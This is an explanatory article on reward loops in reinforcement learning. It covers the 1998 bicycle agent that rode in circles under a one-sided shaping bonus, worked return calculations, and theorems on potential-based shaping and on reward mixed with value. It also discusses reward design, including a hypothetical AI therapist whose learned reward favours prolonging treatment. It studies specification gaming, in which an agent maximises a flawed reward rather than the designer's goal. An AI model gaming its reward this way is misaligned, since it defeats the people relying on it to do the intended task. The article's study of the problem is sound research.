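# Does an agent caught in a reward loop abandon the intended goal?

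## What is a reward loop, and how did the bicycle agent get into one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The designer specifies only how reward is given, not which actions are right, and hopes that an agent that collects a lot of reward will also do the intended job.

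A reward loop is a cycle of states that an agent repeats because each pass yields net reward. An agent in such a loop may continue indefinitely without finishing its task. The most familiar example is the racing boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), but an older and simpler one involves a bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first attempts at the second task, the bicycle went in circles.

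### States, rewards and returns

A reinforcement-learning problem has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a rule for which state follows each action in each state, and a reward for each step. The rule may involve chance. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides from Toronto, uses a version of the bicycle problem small enough to work through by hand. The road has four positions in a row, with the goal just past the fourth. At each step the bicycle moves one position forwards or back. Every move has a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which has a reward of 100 and ends the ride.

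A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. "Always go forwards" is one. "Go forwards at position 1 and back at position 2" is part of another, and a bicycle under that policy shuttles between the first two positions for ever. To say that one policy is better than another, we need a single number for a whole stream of rewards. That number is the return:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward on the first step, R₂ on the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. From position 1, the always-forwards policy produces the rewards −1, −1, −1 and 100. The return is 97 with no discounting (γ = 1), and −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 72.9 = 70.19 with γ = 0.9. The shuttling policy produces −1 at every step without end, so its return with γ = 0.9 is −10.

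A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return ("expected" because outcomes may depend on chance). On this road, the optimal policy is to go forwards everywhere. Optimality depends on the reward, so if the designer changes the rewards for the moves, a different policy may be optimal.

### Learning with a table

The agent has to estimate these returns from experience. The simplest way is to keep a table with one number, called a Q-value, for each combination of state and action. The Q-value is an estimate of the return if the agent takes that action in that state and acts well from then on. The table for the road has seven entries, four for moving forwards and three for moving back, because there is nothing behind position 1. An agent that learns this way is called a tabular agent.

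After each step the agent corrects one entry. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives the standard rule for Q-learning, the best-known algorithm of the family:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and moved to state s′. The first two terms inside the bracket are the reward and the discounted value of the best entry for the new state, which together give a new estimate of the return. Subtracting the old entry from this estimate gives the error, and the learning rate α sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

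Suppose every entry starts at zero, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the bicycle happens to go straight down the road twice. The entries for moving forwards then develop like this:

| Position | After one ride | After two rides | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 70.19 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 79.1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 21.75 | 89 |
| 4 | 50 | 75 | 100 |

The reward of 100 at the goal first affects the entry for position 4. On the second ride it also affects position 3, because the update there uses the value of the next state, which is now 50. It doesn't affect position 1 until the fourth ride. Meanwhile, the early entries are misleading. After one ride, the entry for moving forward from position 2 is −0.5, while the entry for moving backward, which the agent hasn't tried, is 0. An agent that always chose the higher entry would turn round. This is why such agents also need some randomness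 in their choices, particularly at the start.

A tabular agent does not generalize between states. It uses what it learns at position 3 to update position 2 only when it moves between the two, and a state it has never visited keeps its initial value.

### Why designers add reward

The 100 at the end of the road is the task reward, the reward for the outcome the designer wants. A bicycle moving at random will soon reach the goal on a road of four positions, but on harder problems it may practically never reach it. Until it does, the table contains no information about the goal.

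In *Combining Reinforcement Learning with a Local Control Algorithm*, for example, Randløv, Barto and Rosenstein (2000) set a learner the task of swinging up a simulated double pendulum, two rods hinged end to end, and balancing both rods upright with motors too weak to lift them directly. They considered a reward of −1 for every step spent outside a small region around the upright position and 0 inside it. Since the pendulum tends to fall away from that position, a simple learner would hardly ever get near it, and they judged the task effectively unlearnable with that reward. More generally, Wiewiora points out that when the initial entries are too low, a learner can take a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem just to find the goal for the first time.

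The usual remedy is shaping reward, which the designer adds for progress so that the agent has something to learn from before it ever succeeds. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes this as giving the agent some rewards on the way to solving the task, not just for the final outcome. Klassen writes the shaping reward as F and the task reward as R. The agent then trains on their sum, R + F, which we can call the given reward. The update rule has only one reward term, r, and it takes this sum, so the table doesn't record which part of a reward came from the task and which part came from shaping.

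On the toy road, Klassen adds 3 to the reward for each forward move short of the goal. Those moves now earn 2 instead of −1, while backward moves still earn −1. A bicycle that moves forward one position and then back gains 1 and ends where it started. It can repeat this any number of times, which makes it the smallest form of reward loop. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) presents potential-based shaping, a method that rules out such loops.

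### Balancing the bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm first gave their agent only the task of balancing the bicycle. Randløv (1998) described the set-up in a Danish physics magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each step the agent received five quantities: the bicycle's angle of lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, the angle of the handlebars and the speed at which they turned. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight to one side, which gave it nine possible actions.

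The simulated bicycle had a vertical front fork, which made the equations of motion easier to derive but the bicycle harder to ride. After every fall, the simulation put it back at the starting point. The agent got no instruction in riding. In *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Randløv later used a version of the task in which the reward was 0 at every step while the bicycle stayed up and −1 when it fell. She counted the task as learned once the agent kept its balance for 1,000 seconds, long enough to cover 2.8 kilometres. In the run that the magazine article illustrates, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. On average, the agent needed about 500 falls to learn the task.

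The algorithm was Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning. Q-learning uses the best entry for the next state, while Sarsa uses the entry for the action the agent actually takes there. Sarsa(λ) also keeps a short-term record of recent choices, denoted by the λ (lambda). Suppose the agent turns the handlebars a little one way, then the other way, then back, and then the bicycle falls over. The penalty arrives after the last turn, but any of the three may have caused the fall. Sarsa(λ) therefore gives each pair of state and action a number called an eligibility trace. The trace is set to 1 when the agent makes that choice and is multiplied by γλ at every later step. When the algorithm finds an error, it corrects all the entries at once, each in proportion to its trace, so it corrects the entries for recent choices more than those for older ones. With the settings in Randløv's macro-actions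 paper (γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95), a trace halves in about eleven steps.

Randløv and Alstrøm described their balancing agent as a neural network with 3,456 inputs, 9 outputs and no hidden layer, which works as a table. A table can have only finitely many rows, but lean and handlebar angle vary continuously, so the designer divides the range of each of the five quantities into a few intervals. Each combination of intervals is a box, and the agent treats all situations inside a box as the same state. Each input stands for one box. The bicycle is always in exactly one box, so one input is 1 and all the others are 0.

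The output for an action is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the weight on its connection to that output. Because only one input is on at a time, the sum is a single weight. The network has 3,456 × 9 = 31,104 weights, and each is the Q-value of one action in one box. Adjusting one of them changes nothing in any other box, because the network has no hidden layer through which experience in one box could alter the outputs in another. Randløv states in the macro-actions paper that its version of the agent used "table look-up".

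### Riding to the goal

The second task was to keep the bicycle upright and ride it to a particular place. Randløv and Alstrøm warned that this is less straightforward than it may seem, since the agent has to solve two problems at once. The five balancing quantities don't help with navigation, because they contain no information about where the goal is. The task reward also became very rare, because a bicycle that falls over every few metres, or wanders at random once it can stay up, is unlikely to reach a distant goal by luck.

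So the researchers used shaping. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. According to their account, reproduced in Klassen's slides, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

A bicycle circling far from the goal heads roughly towards it for half of each lap and away from it for the other half. The agent earned reward while heading towards the goal and received no penalty while heading away, so each lap brought it back to where it could earn the same reward again. At the speed implied by 2.8 kilometres in 1,000 seconds, a lap would take about 45 seconds on the smallest of these circles and just under two minutes on the largest. A 1,000-second ride, the length that counted as success in the balancing task, would have room for between 9 and 22 laps.

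The 1998 bicycle circled near its starting point, not around the goal as some retellings have it. The difference matters a little, because an agent circling the goal would at least have found it and might seem to have nearly succeeded. *Path following and stabilization of a bicycle model using a reinforcement learning approach* (2026) reports that Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually get the bicycle to a target 1,000 metres away, still with shaping, and with two separate networks.

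They wrote that riding in circles was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", their name for the rule that hands out the given reward, and did not treat it as a malfunction of the learner. Randløv's magazine article says the designer is supposed to choose rewards so that an agent that maximizes them will thereby solve the task. That assumption had failed for the bicycle agent. She also remarks there that an agent in charge of a factory machine is indifferent to the machine's temperature itself, which matters to it only because very high temperatures have led to penalties.

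Later authors have often described agents like this one as pursuing the extra reward instead of the intended goal, and Wiewiora writes of badly chosen shaping rewards "distracting the learner from the intended goals". But he adds in the next sentence that the learner ends up with a policy that is optimal once the shaping rewards are counted. One could therefore object that a tabular agent with such a policy is maximizing exactly the return it was given, and that it never abandoned the intended goal because only the designer had that goal.

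## When is circling the best policy for the reward given?

Whether that objection applies to a particular agent depends partly on its rewards and discount factor. A bonus for progress doesn't make every loop worth repeating, and the same bonus can make a loop the best policy under one discount factor but not under another.

### A loop worth repeating

Suppose an agent is three steps from its goal and must choose between two routes. The direct route takes three steps, each earning a shaping reward of 1 for progress, and reaching the goal earns a task reward of 10. The episode (a single attempt at the task) then ends. The other route is a four-step loop, in which the agent takes two steps towards the goal, earning a shaping reward of 1 for each, and two steps away from it, earning nothing. The agent is then back where it started and faces the same choice again. It can't switch routes halfway.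 As in the first bicycle experiments, the designer has rewarded moving towards the goal but hasn't penalised moving away from it.

The direct route produces the rewards 1, 1 and 11, so its return is

1 + γ + 11γ²

One pass round the loop is worth 1 + γ. Each further pass starts four steps later than the one before and is therefore worth γ⁴ times as much. Adding up the series gives the return from looping for ever:

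(1 + γ)(1 + γ⁴ + γ⁸ + …) = (1 + γ) / (1 − γ⁴)

| Discount factor γ | Return from looping for ever | Return from going to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.52 | 10.81 |
| 0.95 | 10.51 | 11.88 |
| 0.99 | 50.50 | 12.77 |
| 0.999 | 500.50 | 12.98 |

Circling gives the agent a higher return than going to the goal only when γ is above about 0.957.

The direct route can never be worth more than 13, because it has only three rewards. The loop earns half a point per step on average, so its worth depends on how many steps count. That number is roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps at γ = 0.95 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The loop is therefore worth about 10 and 50 respectively, close to the exact figures. A designer may well raise γ to give a distant goal more influence on early choices, but here that makes the loop worth more than the direct route.

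The best policy is either to go straight to the goal or to loop for ever. If the agent makes n passes before going to the goal, its return is a weighted average of the two returns in the table, with weight 1 − γ⁴ⁿ on looping for ever and γ⁴ⁿ on going straight to the goal. An average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers. At γ = 0.99, for example, making ten passes first gives a return of 25.26, about twice as much as going straight to the goal but only half as much as looping for ever. The rewards already collected don't affect the choice, because each time the agent comes back to the decision point, it has the same options and the same future rewards as before.

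Raising the goal reward would stop the circling, but it would have to go from 10 to more than 48.5 at γ = 0.99, and to more than 498.5 at γ = 0.999. To choose a large enough reward, the designer must first find the loop with the highest return.

Under the task reward alone, the direct route is better whatever γ is, because it is worth 10γ² and the loop is worth 0. The shaping reward favours the loop. At γ = 0.99 it adds 50.50 to the loop and 2.97 to the direct route, a difference of 47.53. This outweighs the direct route's advantage of 9.80 under the task reward, so circling is the better policy. At γ = 0.95 the shaping reward still favours the loop by 7.66, but the task reward favours the direct route by 9.03, so the direct route remains better. A safe shaping reward would add the same amount to both routes.

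### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping reward with that property. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s, usually a higher one the closer the state is to the goal. The shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If we ignore the discount, the agent gains reward when it moves to a higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back. Klassen applies this to the short bicycle road by giving its four positions the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. Each forward move still has its bonus of 3, but each backward move now has a penalty of 3. Going forward one position and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, the same as without shaping.

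With a shaping reward of this form, a policy is optimal for the given reward R + F if and only if it is optimal for the task reward R alone. This theorem holds for any environment rules and any potentials.

The shortest proof, which Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, use, is to add up the shaping rewards along a path. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted sum is

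[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the path never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero. The given return is then the task return minus Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence its starting state, so shaping subtracts the same constant from every policy's return and leaves their ranking unchanged. If the environment is random, the same subtraction applies to every possible path and therefore to the average return.

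Ng, Harada and Russell's own proof, as Klassen sets it out, works on the Q-values. The correct Q-values for a problem satisfy the Bellman equation, in which E stands for the average over possible next states:

Q\*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the bracket, add γΦ(s′) to the reward and take Φ(s′) off every Q\*(s′, a′), which leaves the total unchanged. The result is

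Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max( Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped problem, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. The correct table for the shaped problem is therefore the old table with Φ(s) subtracted from every entry for state s. Because the same amount is subtracted for every action in a state, the best action stays the same.

In the worked example, a natural potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, which is −3 at the decision point, then −2, −1, and 0 at the goal. At γ = 0.99, the three steps of the direct route have shaping rewards of 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, while the loop's two steps away from the goal have −0.98 and −0.97. The discounted shaping rewards add up to exactly 3 on the direct route, 3(1 − γ⁴), or about 0.12, for one pass of the loop, and 3 for endless passes. Adding the task reward makes the direct route worth 10γ² + 3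 and leaves the loop at 3. The direct route is therefore better by 10γ² at every γ between 0 and 1, the same margin as under the task reward alone.

So a single pass of the loop still earns something. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that with negative potentials, even an agent that stands still gets a small positive reward at each step. The agent has no reason to linger, though, because heading for the goal earns the same total of 3 sooner.

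The proof needs one more condition if episodes can end. On a path that stops after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish, and the agent influences where it stops. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the potential has to be 0 at any state where an episode ends. He gives a case with two endings, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. If these potentials are kept, the ending with no reward gives the higher shaped return whenever γ is above 10/99.

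The same mistake would bring back the loop in the worked example. Suppose the designer lowers all four potentials by 20, to −23, −22, −21 and, at the goal, −20, which leaves the differences between neighbouring states unchanged. The direct route is now worth 10γ² − 20γ³ + 23 and the loop is worth 23, so circling is the best policy for any γ above one half. Resetting the goal's potential to 0 makes the direct route best again.

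### Shaping as a starting table

Wiewiora gave a different account of why potential-based shaping is harmless. He compared two Q-learners that go through the same experiences. One receives the shaping reward and starts with the table Q₀(s, a). The other receives only the task reward but starts with the table Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). He proved that every experience changes both tables by the same amount.

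The proof is by induction. At the start neither table has changed, so the changes are equal. Suppose they are still equal after some number of steps, and write Δ(s, a) for the change so far in an entry. The agent now takes action a in state s, receives task reward r and arrives in s′. The learner with shaping finds the error

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[ Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′) ] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

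and the learner without shaping finds the error

r + γ max[ Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′) ] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can be taken out of the maximum as γΦ(s′). The two errors are then identical, so the two learners make the same correction and the changes remain equal at every later step.

The two learners' tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a given state. The learners therefore behave alike if they pick the action with the highest entry, if they do so with occasional random exceptions, or if they pick actions with probabilities that depend on the gaps between entries. Wiewiora's result extends to Sarsa and to eligibility traces, and so to the kind of algorithm that trained the bicycle agent.

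Potential-based shaping therefore amounts to an initial guess at the values, which later experience overwrites. Q-learning converges on the correct values from any starting table, as long as the agent keeps trying every action and the learning rate falls suitably. A potential can speed up or slow down this convergence. Wiewiora recommends that designers using a table set its starting values instead of changing the reward. The ideal guess would be the correct values themselves. Klassen notes that with this choice of Φ, the optimal value of every state in the shaped problem is zero, so hardly anything remains to learn.

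A bonus of 1 for approaching the goal enters the update on every approach throughout training. Experience therefore reinforces the bonus instead of overwriting it, and the table converges to values that include it.

### Other kinds of bonus

The second half of the theorem, included in the full statement that *Robusta* (2021) reproduces, covers shaping rewards that aren't potential-based. For any such reward, there is some environment and some task reward for which no policy that is optimal with shaping is optimal without it. The theorem guarantees only that such a case exists, so a given bonus may cause no loop, or do no harm at all, in the environment at hand. The one-sided bonus in the worked example is not potential-based at any γ, yet at γ = 0.95 the best policy is still to go to the goal.

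A designer who chooses a bonus that isn't potential-based, without knowing how the environment works, can't rule out that it changes the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell allowed that further assumptions about the environment might make other bonuses safe, and the calculation at γ = 0.95 is a small example. But knowing that some moves are impossible, such as diagonal ones on a grid, may not be enough. Jenner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the available moves, potential-based shaping is still the only additive kind that always preserves optimal policies, even when the designer has this knowledge.

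Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much the form of the bonus matters. They trained agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid to a goal in the far corner. In one version of the task, a wall with a single gap lay across the grid, and in the other, a line of lava did. The potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled so that it started at −1. Some agents received the proper potential-based reward. Others received a one-sided bonus, equal to any increase in the same potential and zero for any decrease.

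Over any closed loop, the one-sided bonus adds up to half the combined size of the rises and falls in potential, which is positive unless the potential never changes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated that shuttling between two neighbouring squares would be worth about 2.0 with γ = 0.99, while the task reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. None of the 20 runs with the one-sided bonus learned the task, and the trained agents looped in nearly every test episode. With the potential-based reward, agents succeeded in about 90% of attempts on the wall task and 45% on the lava task, averaged over all of training.

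These agents were neural networks with a limited view of the grid, so their loops may not have been optimal, but they are what we would expect from the arithmetic. The experiment also produced loops that the arithmetic doesn't explain. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the length of the shortest path as the potential and narrowed the agent's view, three of ten runs on the wall task never learned and ended up circling, even though the shaping was potential-based. They tested whether the small reward for standing still was responsible by shifting the potential so that standing still brought a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, and the cause is still unknown. The theorem only covers which policies are optimal, and a learner may not find an optimal policy.

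Designers still use bonuses without the guarantee, including for language models. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), on agents that navigate websites, drops the strict conditions on the grounds that the true potentials are unknown in such complicated environments. The theorem doesn't require true potentials, because any fixed Φ preserves the optimal policies, though a poor one may not help the agent learn. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), on reward functions that language models write, warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. A bonus that the agent can earn only once avoids this accumulation. In the worked example, it would reduce the loop's worth to 1 + γ, which is less than the direct route is worth at any γ. A one-time bonus may still change the choice between two routes that pass different milestones.

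### Mixing value into the reward

All the bonuses so far have been for moving towards the goal, but a designer might instead reward the agent simply for being in a promising state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy showed in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) that even a small reward of this kind can make the worst possible policy optimal under the reward given.

Here, a policy is judged by its average reward per step over the long run, without discounting. The true reward r(s) depends only on the agent's current state. The value V\*(s) is the total amount by which an agent that starts in s and acts optimally can expect to earn more, or less, than the long-run average. A state can have a low reward and a high value if it leads somewhere good, as a dentist's waiting room might.

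A reward function r̂ conflates reward and value if, after rescaling it by a positive number c and shifting it by a constant k, it is a mixture of the two:

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV\*

The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. The rescaling and shifting are included because neither changes which policy has the highest average. With β = 0.05, for example, the agent trains on a mixture of 95% reward and 5% value.

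Their example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0. If the agent tries to leave, at each step it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise stays in the common state. At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1, and the agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal, where the reward is M. The terminal goal always leads back to the common state.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It collects 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.186 per step, which is the highest average any policy can achieve. An agent that reaches the instrumental goal and stays there averages −1 per step, the worst possible result because −1 is the lowest reward in any state.

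The instrumental goal has a high value, however, because the terminal goal is one step away. If we set the value of the common state at 0, which the constant k allows, then the instrumental goal has a value of 18.63 and the terminal goal has a value of 19.81. Mixing these values into the reward gives the following results:

| Degree of conflation β | Mixed reward at instrumental goal | Mixed reward at terminal goal | Average mixed reward if the agent always moves on | Average mixed reward if it stays at instrumental goal |
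|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 0.186 | −1 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 19.99 | 0.196 | −0.02 |
| 0.07 | 0.37 | 19.99 | 0.200 | 0.37 |

The best policy changes near β = 0.061. Beyond that point, an agent that maximizes the mixed reward goes to the instrumental goal and stays there permanently, in a single-state reward loop. The terminal goal's mixed reward is still more than fifty times that of the instrumental goal, but each visit to the terminal goal takes the agent about a hundred steps in the common state.

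The theorem of Marklund and colleagues generalizes these figures. However small the degree of conflation, as long as it stays above some fixed minimum, the optimal policy for the mixed reward has a true average of −1 once M is large enough and ε is small enough. Slight conflation may require fairly extreme environments, though. For a degree of 0.01, the proof uses an M above 90,000 and an ε below 1/300. These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary, and the M = 20 case shows that much milder values can be enough for a degree of 0.07.

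The theorem covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues suggest that two features of the environment make it so sensitive, and that other environments with both features may behave similarly. First, some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Second, some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average. The loop example at the start of this section has both features. The agent can reach the goal only once, because reaching it ends the episode. The states on the loop are close to the goal and have no task reward, and the agent can visit them any number of times.

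Klassen describes value as the ideal potential, where the agent earns shaping reward only for changes in value. If V\* served as a potential, an agent that stayed at the instrumental goal would get no shaping reward. Over a long run, the rises and falls in value would cancel, so shaping would add nothing to any policy's average reward. Value is so harmful here because V\* is part of the reward itself, and the agent collects a share of it at every step it stays at the instrumental goal.

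This mixture can arise unintentionally when a reward function is learned from human preferences. Designers commonly show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward on the assumption that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Marklund and colleagues consider the case where people also weigh how promising the situation is at the end of each clip. With unlimited data and comparisons between single steps from the same state, the fitted reward then equals V\* plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this makes staying at the instrumental goal optimal for any M above about 1.01. This result depends on their model of how people choose, and with longer clips they expect a mixture of reward and value. They find a similar pattern in agents that other researchers trained on Atari games with learned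 rewards. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose learned reward counts each short spell in which a patient resists a compulsion. Since a cured patient would leave, the best policy for that reward might be to repeat short spells indefinitely instead of building up to longer ones.

### A different problem

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes shaping as replacing the original decision problem with a new one. The agent trains on the new problem, but the designer still judges it by the original. The two problems have the same solutions if the shaping is potential-based. Otherwise the solutions may differ, and then the designer has given the agent a different problem from the one intended.

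In the worked example at γ = 0.99, circling is the best policy for the reward the agent was given. An agent that walked to the goal would do what the designer wanted, but its return would be 37.73 lower than if it circled. At γ = 0.95, with the same rewards, walking to the goal is better, and an agent that circles gets 1.37 less return than it could have.

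## Whose goal is the intended goal?

Each policy in the worked example has a task return and a given return, and at γ = 0.99 the two are highest for different policies. The designer cares about the task return, but the agent learns only from the given reward. Many accounts of reinforcement learning assume that the designer's preferences and the agent's reward are the same. Some researchers have dropped that assumption and define the intended goal as the designer's.

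### Two rewards

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) observed in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that evolution favours animals that reproduce, but animals learn from more immediate rewards, such as food. They therefore defined both a fitness function, which scores the agent's whole life from outside, and a reward function, which supplies the numbers the agent learns from. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness when a particular agent learns from it in a particular range of environments, and it need not resemble the fitness function.

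In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a Q-learner lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating made the agent not hungry for one step, and each such step added 1 to its fitness. Drinking didn't add to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

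The best of these reward functions gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither. A hungry agent therefore received 0.04 less per step when it was also thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone included a penalty of this kind. The size of the penalty mattered, because some reward functions made quenching thirst so rewarding that the agent stayed well watered but didn't eat often enough.

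Whether a loop is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. The trained agent looped between the food and the water, and the designer would not object to that. Drinking is only a means to eating here, so this is a case where rewarding a means helps, but Marklund and colleagues showed that doing so can also make the worst policy optimal.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, apply the same idea to engineering instead of evolution. They call the designer's reward "objective" and the agent's "internal". Designers usually make the two equal, which they call confounding the rewards. They argue that when an agent has limited abilities, the designer often does better by giving it an internal reward that differs from the objective one. An agent without limits should gain nothing from the change, because the objective reward would already lead it to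 maximize the designer's return.

The test uses a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The bird learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan far ahead, but it can see the worm only when they are on the same square, and it doesn't remember where it has looked.

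The internal rewards in the test had two parts, one for eating and one for variety. The variety bonus was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. It is 0 for an action the bird took one step ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago. The best combination that Sorg and colleagues found gave eating a weight of 0.147 and variety a weight of 0.989. They ran each kind of bird for 200,000 steps at a time and averaged over 200 runs:

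| Bird | Worms eaten per step | Worms eaten in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with the designer's own reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Plans with the best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Has no such limits and keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird with the designer's own reward ate about 1/700 as many worms as a bird that moved at random. It probably found one worm by chance and then kept returning to the same place, because it had no memory of having just been there. The variety bonus sent the successful bird to the other corridors. If we infer an agent's goal from its reward, the successful bird's goal was mostly to do things it hadn't done recently, even though it ate many more worms than the bird whose goal was to eat them.

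In another of their environments, the bird could take a shortcut to the worm through a dark room of two squares, which its location sensor couldn't distinguish. With the designer's own reward, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. It ate 0.0138 worms per step, compared with 0.0895 with the best internal reward, which led it to take the long way round. The repeated trips into the dark room looked much like a reward loop, but they weren't one, because they earned nothing. The agent's reward was identical to the designer's in this case, but an observer who saw only the trips couldn't tell whether the two differed.

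### The reward design problem

Choosing a reward for an agent is known as the reward design problem. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, give one version of it. Write R_O for the objective reward and R for the agent's reward. The designer looks for the R that maximizes

lim E[ (R_O(s₁) + R_O(s₂) + … + R_O(s_N)) / N ], as N grows without limit,

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that result when the agent uses R. Only R_O counts towards the total. R matters because it changes which states the agent visits. The designer's preferences are a fixed part of the problem, and the agent's reward is a choice, like the learning rate.

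Shaping is one way to make this choice, and the one-sided bonus for the bicycle was a poor choice. Potential-based shaping is more restrictive than the problem requires. It allows only rewards that leave the optimal policies unchanged, whereas Sorg and colleagues note that the best reward for a limited agent often leads to different behaviour even in the long run. For example, the bird's variety bonus never fades, because the worms keep moving and the bird has to keep searching.

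*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem through Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent that maximizes reward. Alice first has to settle what the task is, then find a signal that will get Bob to do it. The paper suggests treating reward as part of the second step only. Alice may know every detail of the environment and think of the task in those terms, while Bob may be unable to perceive or represent much of it.

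They allow Alice's task to be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Alice may leave some pairs unranked. A reward function realizes a set of acceptable policies if all of them are optimal and every other policy is worse. Suppose that in the worked example Alice accepts only going to the goal. The task reward realizes this task at any γ above 0. Adding the one-sided bonus or changing γ doesn't change Alice's task, but with the bonus, the reward realizes it at γ = 0.95 and not at γ = 0.99.

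Some tasks can't be realized by any reward that depends only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* gives an example with two states and two actions, in which Alice wants Bob to use a different action in each state and doesn't mind which action he uses in which state. If the two policies that do this are both optimal, then both actions must be optimal in both states, so the two policies that repeat one action are optimal as well. An intended goal can therefore be simple enough to state in a sentence even when no reward of this kind expresses it.

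Alice may also be unsure what she wants. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat even the designer as uncertain about the reward, which the designer could in principle write down but hasn't yet put in the time to. Work on inverse reward design goes further and has the agent treat its given reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, but an ordinary Q-learner doesn't do this.

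Abel and colleagues' results require only that Bob maximizes return. He doesn't have to know that Alice exists or that she has a task, although the names and their description of him as "earnest" make it easy to imagine an employee who has misunderstood his instructions.

### Subjective and objective goals

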